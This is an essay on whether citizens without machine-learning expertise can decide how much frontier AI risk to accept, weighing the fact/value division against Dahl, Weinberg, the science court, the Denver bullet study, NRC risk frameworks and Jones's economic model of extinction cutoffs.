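# Separating technical facts from value judgments about acceptable AI risk

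## What is the argument that lay people can judge AI risk without knowing machine learning?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence may have to decide whether a company can train a model much stronger than any it has built before. Suppose a company asks to train such a model, which it expects to speed up medical research, and a panel of specialists estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will cause a disaster that kills a million people. To decide whether to grant permission, somebody still has to judge whether faster medical research is worth that risk, when most of the people who might die would have no say in the decision and perhaps only a small share of the benefit.

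The model in the example is a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The panel has produced a risk estimate, which describes what harm could happen and how likely it is. The remaining question is risk tolerance, or how much risk a person or society will accept for a given benefit. A regulator can express a tolerance as a risk threshold, a level of risk above which an activity must stop or change. In frontier AI, capability thresholds most often serve this purpose, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards, and they can leave the underlying risk tolerance unstated.

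Many people who want the public to make such judgments favour a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a call for a permanent British assembly on AI and explains that organisers usually design the draw so that the group resembles the wider population. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies on public decisions by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, which promotes them. Their subjects ranged from drug policy to abortion.

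Sceptics reply that people who do not understand machine learning cannot help to govern it. The division-of-labour argument is a common answer to them. It runs as follows:

1. The decision needs both a risk estimate and a judgment of whether the risk is acceptable.
2. Expertise in machine learning gives nobody authority over the judgment of acceptability.
3. Experts can supply the estimate without having already settled whether the risk is acceptable.
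4. So citizens who receive the estimate can competently decide whether to accept the risk, without knowing machine learning.

The argument has a gap, because even if nobody has special authority over a question, everyone might answer it badly. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that most adults can weigh harms and benefits adequately once someone has explained the facts to them. Several of the objections below are to this assumption.

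### Where the objections fall

Premise 1, that the decision has two parts, is hard to dispute. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so someone who cares only about expected deaths will rate the company's plan exactly as bad as an activity certain to kill 1,000 people. Someone else may think a million deaths at once is far more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths, because a country might never recover. Both accept the panel's estimate, and further study of machine learning would not tell them who is right. A sceptic can still object that the premise makes no practical difference in some cases. If everybody would refuse a 1 in 10 chance of the disaster and accept a 1 in a billion chance, people who argue over the licence may be disagreeing only about the estimate.

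Defenders of rule by the knowledgeable dispute the claim that technical experts have no authority over acceptability (premise 2), because they hold that some people know better than others which ends are worth pursuing. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, give the democratic reply, taken from the philosopher David Estlund, that knowing more does not by itself entitle anyone to rule. A claim to rule must be one that the less knowledgeable could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the right experts are. Not all AI specialists claim this authority. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. This is modest support for the premise, since a third party could also be made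 up of technical experts.

Campaigners for participation rely on the same premise. DemocracyNext calls the questions around AI "not just technical". In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore criticizes "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. The signatories called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. She sees the open question as what AI is for, which can't be settled by expertise in computer science.

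Philosophers of science dispute premise 3, that experts can make the estimate without first deciding what is acceptable. The panel had to choose which harms to count and how much evidence to demand before ruling a danger out. According to the argument from inductive risk, the second choice depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm. Christensen and colleagues observe that expert advisers often touch on normative questions, such as how to evaluate levels of risk and how to distribute burdens. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls risk estimates themselves subjective. If these critics are right, citizens who accept the figure of 1 in 1,000 also accept some of the panel's values.

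Premise 3 also has a more practical weakness, which is that experts may give conflicting estimates, and citizens then have to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose work Christensen and colleagues discuss, lists clues that a novice can use: how well each expert argues, what other experts in the field think, the expert's track record, and signs of the expert's interests or biases. No expert has a track record on an unprecedented disaster, so citizens would have to rely on the other clues or on the expert's record with other forecasts.

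The philosopher Jason Brennan disputes the unstated assumption that citizens are competent to judge values. His *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) responds to Thomas Christiano, who proposed a general version of the division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of government and legislators devise the means. Brennan compares this scheme to a yacht whose owner names the destination and whose captain does the sailing, but argues that the comparison fails. He says citizens may reason as badly about values as about facts, since bias and the lack of incentive to think carefully affect both. He adds that many students in introductory political philosophy courses cannot grasp basic issues even with a grade at stake.

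This is better evidence about elections than about assemblies, because a voter has almost no reason to study an issue, whereas a member of an assembly has time, briefings and other people to answer to. Christensen and colleagues report mixed findings on public deliberation overall. The most encouraging findings come from settings like these assemblies, where a representative sample receives balanced information and a moderator runs the discussion. Brennan's evidence about students also shows less than he supposes, because explaining a theory of justice in an exam is a different skill from deciding what danger one would accept for one's family in return for better medicine.

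Brennan next argues, more convincingly, that people cannot form sensible aims without knowing what they would have to give up for each one, so even choosing values takes factual knowledge. In the example, citizens would need to know how much faster medical research would go, whether a weaker model would do nearly as well, and whether a rival would train the stronger one anyway. Machine learning specialists can answer only some of these questions. The argument can meet this objection only if the "estimate" in premise 1 covers benefits and alternatives as well as harms, which would require experts to provide much more than a single probability.

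He also doubts that citizens could check whether the experts had served them. A yacht owner can see whether the boat has reached Bermuda or Haiti, but voters who elect a party to cut unemployment and then see unemployment double cannot tell whether the party failed or whether any other policy would have done worse. Checking is even harder with AI risk. Suppose the company trains its model and no disaster follows. The chance of that outcome was 99.9 percent if the panel was right, and still 90 percent if the true danger was 1 in 10. So when no disaster follows, citizens have almost no way to tell a careful panel from a reckless one.

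### Dahl on nuclear weapons and the guardians

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, had worked through much the same problem for nuclear weapons. In a 1953 essay excerpted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes did not work effectively on atomic energy policy. He treated the problem most fully in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and took up the general theory in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Both books argue against guardianship, the idea going back to Plato that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should govern for the good of all.

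Dahl distinguishes moral knowledge from instrumental knowledge. Moral knowledge concerns which ends are worth pursuing and what one may do to reach them, while instrumental knowledge concerns how the world works, which options are feasible and what their consequences are likely to be. Policy always needs both. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile and adapted from the first of the two books, lists moral questions that nuclear strategy cannot avoid: whether a state may risk a nuclear war to deter one, which targets it may aim at, and whether surrender would ever be better than fighting on. Dahl sees no reason to think that the few people who had set American nuclear policy were specially qualified to answer these questions, and he suspects that their specialised work may have dulled their moral sense.

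Dahl then offers a choice between two strategies. One gives a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill nearly everyone in the United States. The other gives a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. An expert might refine the probabilities, but Dahl argues that there is no expert answer to which gamble to take. This example is his strongest support for premise 2, and the company's application involves the same kind of choice.

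Dahl's use of an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky helps the case for citizens less. Respondents were told that an epidemic would kill 600 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 of them for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose the certain option. When the experimenters reworded the options without changing their logic, most chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl rightly concludes that this weakens the guardians' claim to superior judgment, but it also means that an assembly's verdict on a risk could depend on the wording of its briefing.

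Dahl (1998) gives a later, simpler version of the argument in *On Democracy*, where he compares the expert to a physician. A patient may rely on the doctor's diagnosis and still decide whether to undergo the treatment. Dahl borrows the adage that experts belong "on tap, not on top". He concludes that no adults are so definitely better qualified to govern that they should have complete and final authority.

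That conclusion is narrower than the one the division-of-labour argument needs. Dahl objects to guardians who hold power permanently and whom the people cannot remove. He does not object to delegation itself, so a licensing agency of machine-learning experts that answers to a legislature would pass his test without an assembly. Even if no elite deserves final authority, it doesn't follow that a group drawn by lot will judge a particular risk well. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and competences which some people inevitably have to a greater degree. This objection weakens the case for confidence in the average citizen more than it weakens Dahl's argument, which requires only that nobody's advantage justifies unlimited power.

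Dahl also gives reasons to doubt premise 3. He notes that whether a state may use nuclear weapons first depends partly on how likely any use is to grow into total war, and that moral and empirical judgment are hard to separate in such questions. When almost nothing can be specified exactly, even experts rely largely on impressions and intuitions, including moral ones. Their factual judgments also depend on untested assumptions about how things tend to go. For example, American planners decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics who reasoned from common sense correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. By the time of the lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting a return to single warheads. The planners had misjudged the facts, and the critics caught the mistake without relying on superior technical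 knowledge. Dahl's argument therefore supports keeping the final decision away from experts, but it gives little support for accepting their estimates unexamined.

### A division of tasks for an AI assembly

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, August 2026) considers four tasks a government might give a citizens' assembly on AI and recommends two as its main work. Before any crisis, the assembly would state what society values and how much risk it is prepared to bear. After a crisis, it would review whether institutions had acted legitimately.

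Xiyue leaves the diagnosis of a technical incident to specialists because incidents need quick analysis and assemblies are slow, the work takes specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. The public would have some say in emergency response, since officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance. For example, if the company's model began to behave dangerously during training, the officials who shut it down would already know which powers the public had agreed they could use.

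Limiting the review to legitimacy partly answers Brennan's worry about checking on experts. Citizens would ask whether officials kept within agreed rules, which is easier to establish than whether another response would have worked better. Xiyue's main example fits the scheme less well. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate was given an emissions target and worked out concrete policies to meet it. Its members weighed fairness and burdens, as Xiyue points out, but choosing policies to meet a set target is nearly the reverse of setting a risk tolerance for officials to apply. The list also omits forecasts made before a decision, such as the panel's 1 in 1,000. Estimating the chance of an incident is a different task from diagnosing one afterwards, and values can influence the estimate more.

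### Two cases for public participation

People who want citizens involved in governing AI may be relying on either of two arguments. The argument from separation is the division-of-labour argument that, because facts and values can be separated, citizens can take the risk estimate from experts and make the value judgments themselves. The argument from entanglement rests on rejecting premise 3. If value judgments already shape the estimate, then leaving it to experts gives them part of a decision that belongs to everyone, so citizens have a claim to help examine the estimate. Proponents of post-normal science, an approach to urgent problems with uncertain facts and disputed values, argue along these lines.

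Under separation, an assembly's members would accept the figure of 1 in 1,000 and debate whether faster medical research justifies the risk. Under entanglement, they would also ask the panel why it counted deaths but left out, for example, a lasting loss of political freedom, and what it assumed where evidence was lacking. Lay people would then have to follow some of the technical reasoning, so the sceptic's complaint that they do not understand machine learning is a stronger objection to this approach.

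The two arguments also rest on opposite premises. The argument that citizens are competent assumes that facts and values can be separated, while the argument that they should help make the estimate assumes that the two are entangled. An advocate who makes the second argument gives up the premise of the first. This does not strengthen the experts' position, because the presence of value judgments in an estimate does not entitle them to make those judgments for everyone else. But the advocate must then find another way to explain how people without technical training can examine the estimate well.

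## How have governments and scientists tried to keep facts and values apart?

American scientists and officials have tried to put the division-of-labour argument into practice in disputes over reactors, power lines, police ammunition and toxic chemicals. Each attempt relied to some degree on premise 3, that experts can estimate a risk without first deciding whether it is acceptable.

### Weinberg's trans-science

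In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) was mainly interested in what he called trans-scientific questions, which are questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but science cannot answer. The common view leaves out these questions. It holds that scientists say what a technology can do and what harm it may cause, while politicians decide whether to go ahead. Weinberg also thought this view was oversimplified, partly because ends and means are hard to separate even where science has clear answers.

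One of his examples concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the rate by half of one percent. Regulators cared about the effect of 150 millirems because they had accepted a yearly dose of about that size for some members of the public. Testing the prediction directly would require about 8 billion mice at the 95 percent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 percent.

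Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers draw a tree of possible accidents, each branch starting with the failure of a component, and calculate the total probability from the components' known failure rates. Weinberg gives a typical result of about 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. He distrusts such figures because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way a reactor might fail, and because the result is too small to check. If the figure were right, a country that ran 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years should expect about one accident.

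Weinberg wanted a different institution to handle each kind of question. Scientists would first settle whatever they could by experiment and mutual criticism. The remaining, trans-scientific questions would go to an adversary hearing where opposing experts face cross-examination, like the hearings American licensing boards held before approving a reactor. The political process would then decide whether to proceed. In the dispute over supersonic airliners, for example, Weinberg thought scientists had already established that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The effect of the aircraft's exhaust on the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, so a hearing might help. Whether to build the aircraft was a political question.

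The scheme depends on scientists saying where their knowledge stops, which Weinberg admits they are bad at. In a bitter argument over low-level radiation, neither critics nor defenders of the official standards would concede that the question was unresolvable. He hoped that cross-examination would force such admissions. He also thought that public involvement had made American reactors safer, and noted that Soviet pressurised water reactors had until recently lacked containment shells, which are meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. This comparison is weak evidence because, as Weinberg acknowledges, the United States also had an influential expert committee on reactor safety.

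A letter to *Minerva*, the journal that published Weinberg's paper, called for a further distinction between questions science can never answer and those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters to regulators, who have a reason to wait and pay for research only if it might answer the question.

Weinberg suggests that people could have dealt with low-level radiation, at least initially, on moral or aesthetic grounds, but whether a small dose causes mutations is a question of fact that no moral argument can answer. Citizens can judge how to act while nobody knows the answer. This differs from the job the division-of-labour argument gives them, because they would receive several experts' opinions and an admission of ignorance instead of an estimate. The chance of an AI disaster, which the panel in the earlier example put at 1 in 1,000, is a trans-scientific question in Weinberg's sense,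 so an honest panel might have to tell citizens that its number is an opinion.

### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, the physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for judging disputed science, which became known as the science court. He wanted advocates to argue about the scientific facts in front of judges who were scientists from outside the disputed field. Weinberg would have reserved adversary hearings for trans-scientific questions, because he thought lawyers' methods were a poor way to find out who was right about science.

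The advocates on each side begin by submitting factual claims with supporting documents. A referee finds out which claims both sides accept and tries to mediate disagreements over the rest, often by persuading the advocates to word them more clearly. The judges then hear each side challenge the other's evidence, and they report which of the remaining claims the evidence supports. They don't recommend policies, but officials and voters can use the report to decide what to do.

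In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter adapted from a 1979 article, the sociologist Allan Mazur, with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, defends the idea against the objection that nobody can fully separate facts from values. They reply that full separation is unnecessary and that a referee has to remove only blatant value judgments. Values may stay in a factual statement if all the contending groups share them, or if they are too subtle to affect a practical decision.

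This is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks that even a small value judgment makes an estimate useless. It works less well when the dispute also affects people outside the contending groups. If the company and its critics in the AI example both counted only deaths, the referee would not question that choice, even though other citizens might care just as much about a lasting loss of political freedom.

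Mazur was more worried that experts would word their claims in ways nobody could refute. An opponent of apple juice could claim that drinking five gallons a year has harmful effects, and judges could reject this only with evidence about every conceivable illness. A scientist who opposed supersonic airliners proposed that a court examine whether they would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", a claim that even a tiny reduction would satisfy. Mazur thinks experts usually do this unintentionally, because people under attack tend to state their positions in ways that are hard to refute.

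Mazur tested whether a referee could overcome this by acting as one in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker, who worked at a Veterans Administration hospital, had argued in public hearings that the electromagnetic fields around the lines might be dangerous, while four other experts had argued that they were not. The two sides had been in conflict since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

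Mazur asked everyone for a list of disputed facts, but only Marino and Becker supplied one. They claimed that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that the proposed lines were likely to do so, and that nobody could show any such effect to be harmless. Most of the opposing experts called these claims vague and untestable. Marino and Becker then wrote a new list, in which they predicted that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They named measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time.

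Two of the four experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge, because the critics could always propose another measurement if the first ones showed nothing. He suggested that they fix a complete list in advance. Marino and Becker had also believed that one opponent called biological effects impossible, and the exchange cleared this up when he told Mazur that he held no such view.

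The experiment then stopped because the experts who defended the lines refused to take part in a science court. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". Others feared that a public debate would give their critics credibility, or that an untried court might contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly disputes over political goals. He still thought a court would be worthwhile for people who had not yet taken a side.

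Mazur wrote this account with one of the two parties, although he says he acted independently of them during the exchange. Even so, it shows that separating the facts on paper was easier than getting anyone to debate them. The side that expects to win the policy decision has little reason to risk its position in a new forum, and the referee could not compel anyone to take part. The federal government never established the court.

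### The Denver police bullets

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had more success with a smaller problem. In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, which it said too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, saying it would flatten on impact, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. The city held hearings, and both sides brought in ballistics experts.

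Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, recounts the study that Hammond and Adelman published in 1976. They saw that everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets, so that politicians were acting as amateur ballistics experts and ballistics experts as amateur politicians. They divided the work as follows:

1. Policymakers said what mattered about a bullet. This produced three dimensions: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders.
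2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each dimension.
3. Policymakers were to decide how much weight each dimension deserved. They could not agree, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights.
4. Hammond and Adelman combined the weights with the ratings to find the best bullet overall.

If higher ratings are better on every dimension and the three weights add up to 1, the calculation in the last step is:

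total = (weight on stopping × stopping rating) + (weight on injury × injury rating) + (weight on bystanders × bystander rating)

The ratings must first be on a common scale. Otherwise a dimension with larger numbers would count for more, whatever its weight.

The experts' ratings showed that stopping effectiveness depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depended on how far the bullet penetrated. This was a surprise, because both sides had argued as if a bullet that stopped people better must also hurt them more. Since the two depended on different things, Hammond and Adelman were able to find a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one then in use and was less likely to injure them seriously or to threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. The city council and the other parties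 accepted it, and the police were using it when Dawes wrote.

The table uses invented ratings from 0 to 100 to show how the weights affect the choice. Higher numbers are always better, so a high injury rating means a low chance of serious injury. The last three columns give totals for different weights on stopping, injury and bystanders, in that order.

| Bullet | Stopping | Injury | Bystanders | Total at 80/10/10 | Total at equal weights | Total at 20/40/40 |
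|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 30 | 50 | 45 | 34 | 42 | 44 |
| A | 90 | 30 | 25 | **78** | 48 | 40 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 70 | 66 | **68** | 69 |
| C | 20 | 85 | 90 | 34 | 65 | **74** |

Someone who cares mainly about stopping power should choose bullet A, and someone who cares mainly about injuries should choose bullet C. If the other two dimensions are weighted equally, bullet B ranks first whenever stopping power gets between about 28 and 63 percent of the total weight. People can therefore disagree widely about values and still choose the same bullet. B also beats the old bullet on every dimension, so no set of positive weights would rank the old one higher.

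Dawes reports that something similar limited the disagreement in Denver. Only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and safety and better on at least one. Any reasonable set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

The Denver case answers part of Brennan's objection that people cannot form sensible aims without factual knowledge. The disputants began with a false belief about what they would have to give up, and the ratings corrected it without requiring them to learn ballistics first. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) concluded more generally that policymakers waste knowledge and quarrel needlessly when they fail to handle uncertainty with explicit methods that separate fact from value.

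However, the Denver study did not separate facts from values as fully as the four steps suggest. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together, so giving every dimension equal weight nearly counted the same thing twice. Avoiding harm got about two-thirds of the weight and stopping power one-third. If harm had been a single dimension, each would have got half. The policymakers could not reach a compromise, so the analysts proposed equal weights and thereby answered the hardest value question themselves. The parties did accept the result, which gives it some democratic support, but they might have examined the weights more closely if the new bullet had been worse than the old one in some respect.

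### The National Research Council changes course

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, considered the same separation for regulating toxic chemicals. Critics of the regulatory agencies suspected them of bending the science to suit the rules they wanted to make, and some proposed moving all risk assessment to an independent scientific body. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a committee of the Council advised against this and recommended that agencies continue both to assess risks and to decide how to regulate them, but keep a clear distinction between the two.

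The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Scientists ask whether a chemical can cause a harm such as cancer, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the chemical people encounter. They then combine the answers into a description of the risk, a step the committee called risk characterization. In risk management, which comes afterwards, officials weigh that description against costs, legal duties and political concerns and decide what to do. The Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators adopted the scheme, and it became the standard way to organise such work.

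The committee accepted that risk assessment could involve policy as well as science, because assessors have to choose how to fill gaps in the evidence. Suppose that 10 percent of rats develop tumours at a dose 1,000 times higher than people receive. If risk is proportional to dose, the human risk is 1 in 10,000. If the chemical has no effect below some threshold, the risk may be zero. The rat experiment cannot show which is right, for the same reason that Weinberg's mice could not. The committee found many such gaps. It recommended that agencies write down their assumptions in advance as general guidelines, so that nobody could adjust them to get a desired answer about a particular chemical. The estimates would still reflect the value judgments in those assumptions.

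Thirteen years later, another of the Council's committees concluded in *Understanding Risk* (1996) that problems often started before the assessment did. Agencies had tended to treat risk characterization as a summary that experts wrote for officials after finishing the analysis. Such a summary could be accurate and still fail because it didn't address what the people affected wanted to know. For example, an agency might estimate the cancer deaths from a waste incinerator when its neighbours were worried about asthma, or wanted to know why the city always chose their district.

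Even a simple count of deaths requires a choice of measure. A hypothetical mine employs 1,000 people, four of whom die each year. The owners bring in machinery, and 500 miners now dig the same amount of coal with three deaths a year. Deaths per ton have fallen by a quarter, while each miner's annual chance of dying has risen from 4 to 6 in 1,000. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who reports only one has in effect decided whether to measure deaths against coal produced or miners employed.

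The 1996 committee therefore recommended a process that alternates between analysis and deliberation. Officials, scientists and the people affected discuss which harms to study, which options to compare and which assumptions to make. Analysts then report their results, which may raise new questions for them to study. The committee wanted agencies to get the science right and to get "the right science", meaning the science that bears on what people need to decide. It did not want public discussion to replace measurement, and it accepted that routine decisions need less discussion. But it moved deliberation from the end of the process into the middle, which gives the public a say in how experts make the estimate. This is closer to the argument from entanglement than to the division-of-labour argument.

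Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried something similar twenty years earlier. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares Cambridge's effort with the better-known Asilomar conference of February 1975. The participants at Asilomar, almost all of them life scientists, proposed safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Their proposals formed the core of federal guidelines in June 1976. On the evening the government announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do such research in the city at all. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn. At these meetings, scientists explained their plans to nonspecialists and the public heard debates over rival safety protocols.

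Cambridge's ordinance of February 1977 went further than the federal rules by adding a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. This let people without training in molecular biology examine experts' safety plans in detail and ask for changes. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the rules at least did not drive research away, but it is unknown whether they prevented any accidents.

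### Would the Denver method work for frontier AI?

Hammond and Adelman could compare a few well-defined options. A regulator deciding on the stronger AI model in the earlier example could also list a few options, such as refusing permission, granting it, granting it after more safety tests, or allowing only a weaker model. But these options are less definite than bullets, which behave in much the same way whichever city buys them. The consequences of licensing a model depend on who uses it, how well the company guards it and whether a rival trains a similar one.

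The effects of bullets were also measurable. At about the time of the Denver dispute, the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice had commissioned Army laboratories to compare handgun cartridges by their power to incapacitate, their penetration of common materials and their danger to bystanders. Nobody can run a comparable trial of an AI catastrophe. Developers can test a model for particular abilities and faults, such as whether it can break into a computer network or resists being switched off. To get from those results to a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the panel would need something like Weinberg's accident tree, but it would lack reliable failure rates for most of the branches. Researchers may fill some of these gaps by learning to predict a model's behaviour much better, but a regulator that has to decide this year must do without that knowledge.

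Agreement on dimensions looks easier to reach. The police chief and the civil liberties groups did not need to share priorities to accept that stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders all mattered. People who disagree about AI might likewise accept a list that included deaths, faster medical research, the concentration of power and the distribution of benefits. The list would be longer, and some items would be hard to define well enough for an expert to rate. Somebody would also have to check for overlapping items, such as injury and danger to bystanders in Denver. The 1996 committee's method suits this work better than the 1983 committee's because it involves affected people before the experts start rating.

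Denver was also lucky that one bullet was better than the old one on every count. An AI regulator may sometimes be similarly lucky. For instance, both enthusiasts and sceptics could support a cheap precaution that greatly reduced the danger and hardly delayed research, whatever weights they used. Without such an option, the choice depends on both the weights and the ratings. The parties in Denver trusted the ballistics experts' ratings enough to accept the bullet chosen with them. But AI specialists disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that citizens would have to argue over the ratings before they could make much use of the weights.

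## Is the dispute over AI risk mainly about values or about facts?

The parties in Denver could choose a bullet without agreeing about values because one bullet was better than the old one on every count. A regulator deciding whether to license a much stronger AI model may have no such option, so it matters why people disagree about the licence. If they disagree mainly about how much danger to accept, then under the division-of-labour argument, citizens would decide the part that is in dispute. But if they disagree mainly about how large the danger is, an assembly could agree on how much risk to tolerate and still leave most of the dispute unresolved.

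### Values when everyone accepts the same probability

Economists usually compare gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Let the present be worth U0, a future with successful AI U1, and extinction zero. If p is the chance that AI causes extinction, then developing it has an expected value of (1 − p) × U1, while doing without it keeps U0. The gamble is worth taking if

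p < 1 − U0/U1

If successful AI would make the world 50 percent better, U1 is 1.5 times U0 and the cutoff is 33 percent. If it would make the world only 5 percent better, the cutoff is about 5 percent.

Extinction would also prevent future generations from living. Let F be the value of their lives. Doing without AI is now worth U0 + F and successful AI is worth U1 + F, so the cutoff becomes

p < (U1 − U0)/(U1 + F)

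With U0 = 1, U1 = 1.5 and F = 10, this is 0.5/11.5, or about 4 percent. So two people can agree that the chance of extinction is 10 percent and that AI would make the present 50 percent better, and still disagree about the licence because only one of them gives future generations this weight.

The example assumes that F is the same with or without AI. If success also made the lives of future generations 50 percent better, F would rise from 10 to 15 and the cutoff would go back up to 33 percent. Concern for the future therefore lowers the cutoff only if later generations gain proportionately less from the gamble than people alive now. That could be true if humanity would otherwise develop AI later and more safely, since later generations would then get the benefits anyway. Whether humanity would do so is a question of fact, however much one cares about future people.

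Giving extinction a value of zero is also a choice. Some people think a permanent tyranny run with AI would be worse than extinction. If the feared disaster is as bad as the present is good, its value is −1, and the cutoff in the simple example falls from 33 to 20 percent.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The numbers above are invented. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated the cutoffs using assumptions common in growth economics. In his simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Jones describes the annual risk as "completely made up" and uses it to show how the trade-off works.

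Society should keep running the AI as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk, here 10, is higher than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average annual consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so that value rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

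How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (γ, or gamma), which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

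The risk estimate matters just as much. When γ is 1, society should never switch the AI on if growth divided by annual risk is below 6. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, that ratio is 5. An error of one percentage point in the experts' figure can therefore change the acceptable chance of extinction from 1 in 3 to zero.

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble in which the highest chance of extinction worth accepting is 1 − U0/U1. U0 and U1 are the wellbeing of everyone alive now and later, discounted over time, without and with AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable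 chance of extinction in each case.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when γ is 2 or 3, because people at American living standards already have close to the most well-being that consumption can provide. Under Jones's assumptions, with γ at 2, the future is worth 325 units without AI, 342 with AI and 10 percent growth, and 350 with unlimited consumption from the start. AI therefore makes the future about 5 percent better, as in the second of the invented examples.

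Longer lives justify much more risk because an extra year of life does not run into this ceiling. They also reverse the effect of giving more weight to later years. When Jones does this in the case of infinite consumption, with γ at 2, the cutoff falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves it. In a simpler case where AI only doubles everyone's lifespan, a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

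These results show how hard it is to separate the values in a cutoff from the facts. Whether AI would halve the death rate is a factual question, and with γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, halving it raises the cutoff from 5 to 29 percent. Economists can estimate people's risk aversion from their behaviour, but applying one figure to everybody in a decision about extinction is a moral choice. Jones makes such a choice himself. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. He finds that unappealing, which he says is consistent with economists' common practice of assuming a higher γ.

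### What expected utility leaves out

A single cutoff for all of society can hide who gains. Suppose AI would double the value of life for half the population and do nothing for the other half. The average rises from 1 to 1.5, so the cutoff is 33 percent. Taken separately, the half that gains should accept a risk of up to 50 percent and the other half should accept none, although both would die in the same disaster. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption would do more for them. But that is true only if they get the extra consumption, and the model assumes that everyone does.

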